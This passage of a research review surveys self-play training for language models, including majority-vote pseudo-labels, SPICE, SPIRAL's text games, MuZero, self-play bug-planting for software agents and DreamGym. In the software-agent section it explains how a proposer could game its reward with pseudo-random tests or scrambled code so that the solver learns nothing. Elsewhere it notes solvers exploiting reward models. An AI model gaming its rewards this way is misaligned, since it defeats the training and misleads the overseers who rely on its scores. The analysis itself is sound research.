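Suppose the question is how many ways there are to arrange four different beads on a bracelet. The right answer is 3, because a bracelet can be rotated and flipped over. The solver gets 6 if it counts flipped arrangements as different. If six of its ten answers are 6 and four are 3, then p is 0.6, the proposer's reward is 0.8 before any penalty, and the question is added to the training set with the label 6.

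During training, the solver attempts the question five times. Suppose three attempts give 6, the false label, and two give 3, the correct answer. The average reward is 0.6, so each wrong answer scores 0.4 above average and each right answer scores 0.6 below it. With the correct label, each right answer would have scored 0.6 above average and each wrong one 0.4 below, so the false label exactly reverses what the solver learns from this question.

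If the share of 6s later rises to eight in ten, R-Zero will discard the question as too easy, although the solver is only giving the same wrong answer more often. *Tempo-Zero* shows how common such mistakes can be in a harder domain, questions about video, where a program's record supplied the true answers. A majority vote would have given the wrong label to 52.5% of 7,420 groups of attempts. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight attempts chose the same wrong option.

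*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on its own most common answer to each problem from the 2025 AIME competition. Nearly all of these answers were wrong. During training, the share of the model's attempts that gave the most common answer rose toward 100%, while its accuracy fell to zero.

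### Gains and label quality by round

Huang and colleagues followed a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through four rounds and averaged its scores on seven mathematics tests. They also had two stronger language models, Gemini and GPT-4o, check samples of the majority labels.

| Round | Mathematics average | Labels correct, according to Gemini | Labels correct, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
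| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 79% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 69% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 63% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | |

Of the 6.5 points gained by round 3, 5.5 came in the first round. Questions from an untrained proposer raised the average to 45.0, so some of the improvement did not require a trained one. Qwen models can also improve under random rewards, which makes it hard to say how much this one learned from its labels.

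The labels got worse because the questions got harder. The solver from the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. Chengsong Huang, the paper's first author, told VentureBeat that the decline in label quality is a fundamental problem for this approach and called R-Zero a proof of concept.

Bad labels only partly explain why improvement stopped. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion model was still improving when only 49% of its were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on its own output also makes a model's output less varied and strengthens its existing biases. When they used one model for both roles, its score peaked at 47.3 in the first round, and by the third round only 33% of its labels were correct. They suspect that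 a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

Later systems have improved for more rounds, but the limit remains. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a system that chooses questions by diagnosing the solver's errors and requires the most common answer to be well ahead of the second most common. The system's average mathematics score peaked in the fifth of seven rounds, and an error that most attempts share can still pass its filter.

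### Why so many wrong labels did so little harm

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model can improve even when half of its labels are wrong. Each training step adds up the changes from many questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to it. In the bracelet example, the other questions in the batch can outweigh the false label. Correct labels tend to push the model in a common direction, while unrelated mistakes push it in different directions and largely cancel out.

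To test this, Wilson and colleagues changed the rewards for one set of answers and measured the cosine between the resulting expected update and the update from correct labels. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative cosine means the new update points partly backward. Reversing about 30% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share with a single rule that marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right lowered it to −0.13. Mistakes from a majority vote had an effect like that of the random reversals.

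Correct labels still gave better results over a whole run. Before training, the model's majority answer was right on 74.7% of the MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 84.5% with correct labels and 77.2% with voted labels.

These runs used a varied set of problems written by people. If a proposer keeps writing versions of the same few problems, the solver could make the same mistake on all of them, and those mistakes would add up instead of cancelling out. Wilson and colleagues expect the same danger when training repeats the same questions many times. This may have happened in the AIME experiment, since that competition has only 30 problems.

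### Language Self-Play

A majority vote needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so self-play on open-ended requests has to score responses another way. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) applied self-play to such requests with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to follow instructions. The model is prompted to write an instruction, then responds to that instruction several times.

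Most of the judging comes from outside the model. Skywork-Reward-V2, a separate reward model trained on preference data, gives each response a score R, which the solver learns to raise. In the basic version, the proposer receives the negative of the average score, so the game is zero-sum and the proposer learns to write instructions that the solver handles badly.

The easiest way to get bad responses is to write a bad instruction, so the full version adds a quality rating. A frozen copy of the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, giving one point for each criterion met, such as whether the instruction is clear and whether the user would like the style of the response. Both roles receive this rating in addition to their other reward. Suppose that responses to a sensible instruction average 2 on the reward model's scale and 6 on the quality rating, while responses to a nonsensical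 one average −1 on the reward model's scale and 1 on the quality rating.

| Instruction | Proposer's reward without the rating | Proposer's reward with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | −2 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| Nonsensical | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The rating makes the sensible instruction the better choice. It also means the game is no longer zero-sum, so both roles can gain from the same exchange if the judge scores it highly.

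Kuba and colleagues tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4o comparing each response with the original model's. They count ties separately and put the original model's win rate against itself at one third. Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions raised the win rate to 40.9%. Self-play without those instructions reached 40.6% with the quality rating and 40.1% without it. Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the differences among the three trained models mean little.

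The rating made more difference when self-play continued from the model already trained on existing instructions. The win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the rating and fell to 40.0% without it. On the conversational questions in the Vicuna part of the test, the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but performance fell on Koala, a set of typical requests to chatbots. Kuba and colleagues think the training favoured structured instructions.

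In some earlier experiments without the rating, self-play degenerated into nonsense. With a different reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code wasn't useful. Scores from that reward model also rose without any improvement on AlpacaEval, so the results depended heavily on the choice of outside judge.

The seven criteria do not include factual accuracy. After 1,000 steps, the proposer generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. The solver's design lists the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but the actual figure is about 11 times. A response like this can still earn a high rating for being clear, complete and well organized.

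### Proposers that keep writing the same problems

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) found that the problems written by R-Zero's proposer lost most of their variety between the first and second rounds. Measures of repeated wording barely changed, because the proposer was rewording the same kinds of problem. R-Zero's repetition penalty, which also compares wording, did not prevent the loss of variety.

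Their remedy is to stop the proposer from using a random 15% or 25% of its vocabulary, chosen anew for each batch, so that it cannot rely on any fixed sequence of words. They ran five rounds with a version of R-Zero that trains the solver on the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority answer.

| Average on six mathematics tests | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
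| Untrained | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Self-play with the full vocabulary | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% of the vocabulary removed | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% of the vocabulary removed | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The larger model gained almost nothing from ordinary self-play but 4.9 points with the stronger restriction. The smaller model did worse with a quarter of its vocabulary removed than it did with ordinary self-play.

Vocabulary dropout adds only randomness to the loop, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. In every version, the proposer's share of correct answers fell to between 32% and 39% by the last round. At the larger size, removing a quarter of the vocabulary nearly tripled the number of problems of suitable difficulty, from 510 to 1,408. The number of these with correct answers only doubled, from 163 to 325, so a smaller share was correct.

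Dineen and colleagues also trained new 4-billion-parameter models only on problems whose answers GPT-5-mini had confirmed. Models trained on the problems written under the restriction averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for those trained on the ordinary ones. This suggests that the extra variety is useful in itself, but the comparison relied on an outside model to remove the errors.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, rewards variety of subject matter directly. The system, Prism, sorts about 12,500 human-written problems into 128 groups by meaning and assigns each new problem to the nearest group. The proposer's reward is

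r = g(p) × (1 + 5e^(−n/m))

Here g(p) is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree and is 0 outside the range from 50% to 90%. The number n is a running count of recent problems in the group, and m is the average count over all groups. At the same level of agreement, a problem from a group with a count of 0 earns 6 times g(p), while one from a group with an average count earns about 2.8 times g(p).

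Prism scored 3.98 points higher than R-Zero on AMC, an American school competition, and 3.68 points higher on Minerva Math. It was the best of six self-play systems on six of seven tests. Prism also starts each new proposer from the latest solver and aims for a higher level of agreement than R-Zero, so variety may not account for the whole gain. Prism brings a map of the topics that people have thought worth asking about into the loop from outside. The map contains no answers, and the labels still come from a majority vote.

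### Scores that fall even with an outside grader

Scores can rise and then fall, much as R-Zero's did, even when an outside grader judges the answers instead of the model itself. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5 models on a fixed set of programming problems and rewarded them only when a code grader accepted the solution. In one long run, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. Lin argues that training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows its answers until it loses more general skills.

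To see what would prevent this, Lin split training into ten stretches of 20 steps, each starting where the last one ended, and repeated the runs with different random seeds. The 7-billion-parameter model finished with an average success rate of 11.8% under a basic policy-gradient method and 20.7% under GRPO, the method R-Zero uses. Lin also tried stopping each stretch soon after the point where the previous one had peaked and continuing from the best saved copy, which gave 22.2% with the basic method. Under both methods, the success rate still fell by about 17 points from its peak within a typical stretch.

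The grader tested every program, so it supplied new information throughout. Reliable verdicts are therefore not enough to keep training stable, and some of R-Zero's decline might have happened even with correct labels. Early stopping requires a trustworthy measure of when performance has peaked, which a self-judging system lacks because agreement among its answers can keep rising while accuracy falls.

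### Answers taken from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the vote with answers based on documents. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question and an answer based on the passage. The solver, which is the same model without access to the passage, earns a reward for giving that answer.

The solver makes eight attempts, each scored 1 or 0. If V is the variance of these scores, which equals s(1 − s) for a solve rate of s, the proposer earns

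r = exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02)

A question gets a reward of 1 if the solver answers it correctly in four of eight attempts, 0.82 if it does so in two, and 0.04 if it never does. Asking about an obscure fact the solver can't know therefore gets little reward.

In one example, the passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer wrote a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later, it wrote a problem about an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The problem gave the diameters of the moon and star and the distance to the moon, and required finding the distance to the star. The answer was the passage's figure for the distance to the Sun.

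| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 43.0 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 |
| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 |

These are averages over eleven tests, seven in mathematics and four in general reasoning. In a separate comparison on the smaller model, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. Removing the documents took away both the answers and the wide range of subjects they supply, so the comparison does not show which matters more.

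The choice of documents affected what the model learned. The smaller model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning with mathematical documents alone, and 44.4 and 37.0 with general documents alone. R-Zero has no comparable choice because all its questions come from what the model already knows.

A document is still a weaker check than an interpreter. The passage may be wrong, or the proposer may misread it. Harder questions also depend more on the proposer's own reasoning. In the eclipse example, the passage contains the final number, but only the proposer's calculation ensures that it answers the question.

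*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies proposer-solver training to models that use a search engine, so the model gets information it did not have from the search results. In the programming version of *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the proposer writes five tests for each problem and a computer runs the solver's program on them. These runs add information about how the program behaves, but the expected results still come from the model. Accuracy on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, rose from 32% to 39%.

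### Advice, planning and essays

Most of this progress has been on questions with short, definite answers. Huang and colleagues state that R-Zero depends on tasks where correctness is objective, and that creative writing and dialogue remain difficult. SPICE can draw on documents about almost anything, but its questions are either multiple-choice or answered with a number, an expression or a short text. A model might learn facts about medicine or law this way and so give better advice, but the experiments did not test its advice.

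Language Self-Play comes closest to covering essays and advice, and it trains the model to write what a judge prefers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such judges go wrong, using 150 pairs of responses in which a judge might prefer the worse one for its length, formatting or tone. Nine models, including two built to act as judges, picked the better response in 36% to 54% of cases, about as often as by guessing. With a written list of criteria, they were right in 64% to 84%. The list comes from outside the self-play loop, so someone has to know in advance what a good answer to each kind of request should contain.

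Researchers are still trying to extend self-play in this direction. *G-Zero* (2026) targets open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. A judge made from the same model faces the problem that Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues raised about the proposer's answers, unless judging a response is easier than writing one. Judging may be easier for an essay's clarity or structure, but this is less likely for a plan or advice, whose value depends on what happens when someone follows it, and none of these systems observes that.

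## SPIRAL, in which language models play text games

The rules of a game decide who won, so nobody has to judge quality, as they would with an essay or a plan. Several groups have therefore had language models play text games against themselves. This restores the two opposed players, exact simulator and exact result of earlier self-play in games. But skill at a simple game is of little use in itself, so the method's value depends on whether the training also helps with other tasks.

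### Adversarial Taboo

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses a word game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker receives a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. If the word is "bread", the attacker might ask how to make a sandwich, but cannot say "bread". The defender tries to work out the word and may guess once, winning if the guess is right and losing if it is wrong. The game is a tie if nobody has won after five turns. A program decides the winner by searching the text for the word and variants such as plurals.

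LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B could not reliably follow these rules, so Cheng and colleagues first trained them to imitate games that GPT-4 had played. The models then went through three rounds of self-play on a list of about 50,000 common words, learning only from the winner's turns. Cheng and colleagues mixed in ordinary instructions and answers to preserve the models' general language ability.

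LLaMA-2's average on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and 52.6 after self-play. Baichuan-2's rose from 54.2 to 55.5 and then 56.8. Further training on ordinary instructions alone after imitation gave 51.2 and 55.8, so self-play itself added only about one point. Training on Twenty Questions and Guess My City, two word games in which the players don't compete, left LLaMA-2 slightly worse than before training. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the adversarial rules, but also note that Guess My City covers a narrower range of topics.

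### One model in both seats

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the imitation stage and used three short games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker has only three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card, and can then bet another chip, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade goods such as wheat and wood, which are worth different amounts to each of them. A trade can benefit both players, but the game still ends with one winner or a draw, so the rewards are zero-sum.

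At each turn, the model reads a description of the game and its role, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. A program makes the move and gives the new position to the same model, which now plays the other role. The winner receives a reward of +1 and the loser −1, and both receive 0 for a draw. Training makes the winner's whole text, including the reasoning, more probable and the loser's whole text less probable.

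One role may have an advantage, however. By the end of training, the player who moved first won 62% of the games. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the rewards, b, for each role in each game, and trains on the difference between the reward R and this average:

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R

A = R − b

If the first player wins 62% of games and loses the rest, b settles near 0.24 for that role and −0.24 for the other. A win then counts for about 0.76 if the model moved first and 1.24 if it moved second. Without this adjustment, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per turn to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

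### Gains on tests without games

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on six sets of mathematics problems and two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. The table gives averages over the eight tests.

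| Starting model | Before training | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on every model, and doubling the number of games the models imitated made almost no difference. When Liu and colleagues repeated the 4-billion-parameter runs with three random seeds, the gap between self-play and imitation was about ten times the reported margin of error. Still, imitation alone gave that model just over half the gain that self-play did.

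They also trained the smallest model on Kuhn poker against fixed opponents.

| Opponent in training | Average on the eight tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 34.0 |
| Mistral-Small-3 | 29.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 33.4 |
| Itself | 43.4 |

Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. In training against Gemini, the model won no games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, it won 51–52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues conclude that a fixed opponent lets the model exploit one set of habits, whereas self-play keeps requiring better reasoning. Unequal strength can explain the slow start against Gemini, since a model that always loses gets no useful signal, but it explains the later stages poorly, because either side could win by then.

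### Evidence of shared reasoning patterns

Liu and colleagues wanted to find out what carried over from poker to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring patterns in the model's reasoning in 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows how often three patterns appeared late in training.

| Pattern | Poker games | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
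| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognizing regularities | 35% | 45% |

In poker, for example, a player who holds the jack and faces a bet will lose two chips by calling and one by folding, so folding is better. Liu and colleagues argue that the model learns such habits from games and then applies them to mathematics. These habits became more common during training, but that doesn't show that the games caused the increase. Splitting a problem into cases is ordinary mathematical practice, and a model that had improved without games might also do it more often. In the paper's main example of progress, the model labels the three parts of one question "Case 1", "Case 2" and "Case 3", which is closer to formatting than to case analysis.

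Liu and colleagues also trained a separate specialist model on each game and tested all three on Pig, a dice game about when to stop rolling. Each specialist won more than 97% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, compared with 0.2% for the untrained model, so most of the improvement did not depend on which game the model was trained on. When the specialists played each other, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1%, which may reflect skill with probabilities learned from poker.

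Some of the improvement probably came from learning to give a usable answer. Before training, the model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini, while a player making random moves won 24.5%. At first, training games lasted 1.7 moves on average. Nobody can complete a line in tic-tac-toe before the fifth move, so many of these games must have ended early, most likely because of invalid moves.

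In another experiment, reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average from 34.0 to 46.0, only slightly more than the games did. Training on the problems and then on the games raised it to about 48. Because this combined gain is much smaller than the sum of the separate gains, the games and the problems may largely bring out the same existing ability.

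### The objection from random and wrong rewards

Such an ability can emerge even when the rewards are meaningless. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's large gain from random rewards, mentioned in connection with Absolute Zero, was reported in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). In the same paper, rewarding the model only for matching wrong answers still raised its MATH-500 score by 24.1 points, most of the gain it made when rewarded for correct answers. Rewarding any answer in the required format raised the score by 13.8 points.

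Shao and colleagues attribute much of this to the model's habit of writing solutions as Python code without running it. The model was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it did not, and training made the habit more common whatever the reward. The revised version of their paper explains that random rewards could have this effect because the algorithm limits, or "clips", how far each update can change the model, which can favour behaviour that is already common. SPIRAL also clips its updates. Llama and OLMo models gained little from meaningless rewards or got worse, though *Checking the Checkers* cites one study that found gains outside the Qwen family.

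SPIRAL mostly uses the newer Qwen3 models, whose scores can also be easy to change. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B-Base begin its answers with "Alright". On 120 AIME competition problems, this alone recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

SPIRAL's best evidence against the objection comes from the runs against Gemini and Mistral, which used the same model and the same game but did not raise the average. If any reinforcement learning on game text were enough to bring out the ability, these runs should have helped too. Liu and colleagues also compare the random opponent to random rewards, but this is weaker evidence because the result against a random opponent still depends on how well the model plays. A direct test would keep self-play and decide the winner by tossing a coin. Liu and colleagues do not report one, though the 2026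 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends controls of this kind.

Among the starting models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the cleanest test, because Shao and colleagues found that meaningless rewards did not help it. SPIRAL raised its average score by 2.0 points, compared with 1.1 for imitation, though Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for this model. Octothinker, also a Llama model, gained 8.0 points, but its developers had given it extra mathematical training to prepare it for reinforcement learning, so it may respond more like Qwen. Nearly half of its total gain came from the two multiple-choice tests. It began at 22.1% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so part of that gain may reflect more usable answers.

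### A retest on four models

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used SPIRAL's three games but trained each model in two stages, first by imitating Qwen3-32B's games and then by self-play. It averaged the scores over 13 tests.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
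| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 |

Game data improved GLM as well as Qwen models, but it did not improve Mistral-Nemo. Self-play added at most 1.9 points after imitation, which suggests that a stronger model's written reasoning can supply most of the same benefit. This is consistent with SPIRAL, where self-play replaced imitation. Imitating the same amount of the stronger model's reasoning on non-game problems brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 60.8, almost exactly the same score as SPIRAL's games.

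Li and colleagues also tested whether the model was only learning the answer format. They trained it on the moves from a larger collection of games, with the reasoning removed, and the smallest model's average fell to 28.8. The format alone does not produce the gain. But this training also teaches a model to answer without thinking, so the test doesn't show how much a model gains from learning the format while still reasoning.

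### What games can and cannot supply

Self-play gives a language model an unlimited supply of opponents at its own level, and they cannot win by writing an impossible problem, as a proposer can. But self-play does not supply variety. Kuhn poker, for example, has only six possible deals, and Liu and colleagues found that SPIRAL's gains levelled off in longer runs.

*GameSmith* addresses this by having a language model write new games, 26 in all. Fixed code assigns the rewards, so the new games stay zero-sum. A second model writes its own version of each game from the same description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever give different outcomes. Imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 59.1 with 4 families of games and to 63.5 with 23, using the same amount of training data. Self-play on the full collection, with a different way of adjusting the rewards, raised the model from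 62.5 after imitation to 64.9.

Training on more games does not teach a model facts it lacks. When Qwen3-4B-Base imitated play from the larger collection, its average rose by 28.5 points on logic tests but only 6.7 on tests of knowledge. Mistral-Nemo's knowledge score fell from 34.1 to 28.4 after it imitated play from the three original games. A model that reasons better can make more use of facts it already has, which may be why SPIRAL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's MMLU-Pro score from 47.2 to 58.5.

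But playing tic-tac-toe won't correct a model that has learned the wrong melting point for iron. Adversarial Taboo covers far more subjects, but both players are copies of one model and share its mistakes. If the model classifies whales as fish, the attacker's talk of an enormous fish may lead the defender to guess "whale", and the defender's win will reinforce the mistake.

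## Software agents, and simulators that are themselves learned

A language model working as an agent may need dozens of steps to fix a program or place an order on a website. At each step it runs a command or clicks a button, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. The rules of Go specify the result of every move, but nobody has written down the result of every click. Developers can let the agent practise on the real software, which is slow and sometimes risky, or they can train a second model to predict how the software would respond. DeepMind had already shown with board games that a program can plan using rules it has learned.

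### MuZero

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, which searches much as AlphaZero does but without knowing the rules. It learns three functions:

- The representation function turns the board, or the recent screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
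- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

MuZero evaluates a move and the opponent's reply by applying the representation function once, the dynamics function twice and then the prediction function. Tree search needs only the probabilities, values and rewards, so MuZero doesn't have to reconstruct the board, and training doesn't require the hidden state to resemble one.

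Training starts from a position in a finished game and applies the dynamics function to the next five moves played, one at a time. At each step, it compares the predicted probabilities with the search's visit shares, the predicted value with the final result, and the predicted reward with the real one. If the dynamics function ignored a capture, the predictions a few moves later would tend to be wrong, and training would correct them.

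MuZero replaces the game's rules with learned ones only during its search. The real rules still determine the result of each move it plays and who wins. This limits the damage from errors in the learned rules. If they make a bad move look good, MuZero plays it in a real game, tends to lose, and learns from the loss.

In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero. Searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with the perfect rules when both had ten seconds per move, although its searches in training took only about a tenth of a second. In Atari video games, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate than in Go. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per Atari game, or about ten and a half years of play at 60 frames per second. Another version, which searched its old games again with newer networks, used only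 200 million frames, or 39 days of play, but its median score was about 7 times the human level, compared with about 20 times for the original.

### Planting bugs and repairing them

Software can serve as its own simulator if the agent works on a copy. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) took this approach at Meta in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, using a 32-billion-parameter model and a collection of code repositories. A repository holds a program's source code, usually with tests that check whether the program works. One prompt makes the model a proposer, which plants a bug, and another makes it a solver, which repairs the bug.

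The proposer finds out how to run the tests, changes the code so that some of them fail, and then deletes or weakens tests to hide the bug. The solver receives the broken program and the tests that the proposer removed. In a calendar program, for example, the proposer might delete the code that reads dates, along with a test requiring "3 May" to become 05-03. The solver would then have to write code that passes that test.

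A bug reaches the solver only if it passes a series of checks, most of which involve running the code:

- The chosen test files exist in the original repository and include every file the proposer weakened.
- The proposer's scripts run the tests and correctly report which ones pass.
- Enough tests pass on the original code.
- The bug changes a minimum number of code files and makes a minimum number of passing tests fail.
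- Some of the failing tests pass once the proposer has weakened them.
- Restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass, so every change contributes to the bug.

The system erases the repository's history so that the solver cannot look up the original code. It also restores the original test files before scoring a repair, so the solver gains nothing by editing them. The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix.

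If s is the solve rate, the proposer's reward is

r = −1 if the bug fails the checks

r = −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − 1.8s if 0 < s < 1

With eight attempts, a bug that the solver repairs once earns 0.775, and one that it repairs four times earns 0.1. Very hard bugs are a poor bet, because often no attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

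This is about −0.28 at p = 0.05 and reaches its maximum of 0.37 at about p = 0.26.

The model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on the same repositories with human-written problem descriptions and ready-made tests, and that version scored lower on both benchmarks throughout training. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary English, which self-play never used, so the gain did not come from practising that format. Comparisons on SWE-bench Verified have a standard error of about two points, so the overall gain is clear, but small differences between methods could be due to chance.

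People still wrote the repositories, most of the tests in them, and the proposer's instructions. When the instructions simply asked for bugs, the proposer tended to make one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with undoing past changes from the repository's history worked best.

The difficulty reward made almost no difference compared with rewarding any bug that passed the checks. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single number based on eight attempts is too noisy to teach the proposer what makes a bug hard. A solver trained only on stored bugs from an earlier run improved less than one that received fresh bugs from a proposer that was still learning.

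### How a proposer could win without teaching anything

More self-play should bring a chess or Go program closer to perfect play. Wei and colleagues argue that this is not true of their system, because a sufficiently clever proposer could earn its highest reward forever while the solver learned nothing. The proposer could write a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time. If the checks required a consistent result, the test could calculate a pseudo-random number from the text of the solver's code, so that each repair would always pass or always fail, regardless of whether it was correct. Even with fixed tests, the proposer could hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver could not find it.

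A less clever proposer could stick to one narrow kind of task and keep the solve rate at the ideal level by adjusting the task's length. Long multiplication, for example, can always be made harder by adding digits. But the solver would learn nothing beyond that kind of task.

These strategies are theoretical, and the problem Wei and colleagues observed was simpler, namely trivial bugs. They recommend basing problems on large and varied collections of real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's English without continued training on human language, because of the problem with conventions seen in Diplomacy.

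In Agent0, another system from 2025, a proposer writes problems and a solver can run code while working on them. The proposer gets a higher reward for problems that lead the solver to run code. Running code can prevent arithmetic errors, but Agent0 still treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If most of the solver's attempts misread a question in the same way, training can reinforce the mistake, as it can in R-Zero.

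### DreamGym, where a model plays the website

A website is harder to copy than a code repository. WebArena, a test for agents, uses working copies of an online shop, a forum and other sites. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), Chen, Zhao and colleagues managed to run only four WebArena sessions at once, whereas DeepMind ran 16,000 StarCraft matches at once for each agent. The paper's alternative, DreamGym, trains a language model to simulate the website.

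When the agent clicks "Add to cart", the simulator receives the task, everything that has happened so far, the click, and a few similar steps from a store of past examples. It reasons about what the click should do, then writes the next page as a short list of its contents, leaving out most of the code a browser would need. The same model also gives the reward, which is 1 if the agent has completed the task and 0 otherwise. It acts as the proposer too, writing variations of the tasks that the agent completes closest to half the time.

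The table shows success rates for an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, always tested in the original environment. WebShop is an imitation online shop, and ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text.

| Where the agent trained | Real steps in agent training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
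| DreamGym, then original | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The count of zero real steps excludes the data used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues used 3,600 recorded episodes from WebShop, 5,200 from ALFWorld and 4,800 from WebArena. At about ten steps per episode, that is roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment, around half as many as ordinary training used. However, many of these recordings already existed, and an agent trained in a simulator built from only 10,000 WebShop steps still succeeded more than half the time.

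The WebArena result is less impressive than it may look. The test has 165 tasks, so 6.1% and 9.1% correspond to 10 and 15 successes. The paper's text gives a success rate above 30% on WebArena, but its table shows 9% to 15% for every agent trained only in DreamGym. Training on the original sites was also hampered by having only four sessions and a scoring program that misjudged some tasks.

The agents' training carried over between similar environments. Agents trained on simulated WebShop tasks did better on WebArena than agents that had imitated recordings from WebArena, and the same held in the other direction. Performance dropped sharply when the agents moved from websites to ALFWorld.

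Chen and colleagues also prove that improvement in the simulator carries over to the real environment if it is larger than two penalties. One depends on how much training changes the agent's policy, and the other on the simulator's errors:

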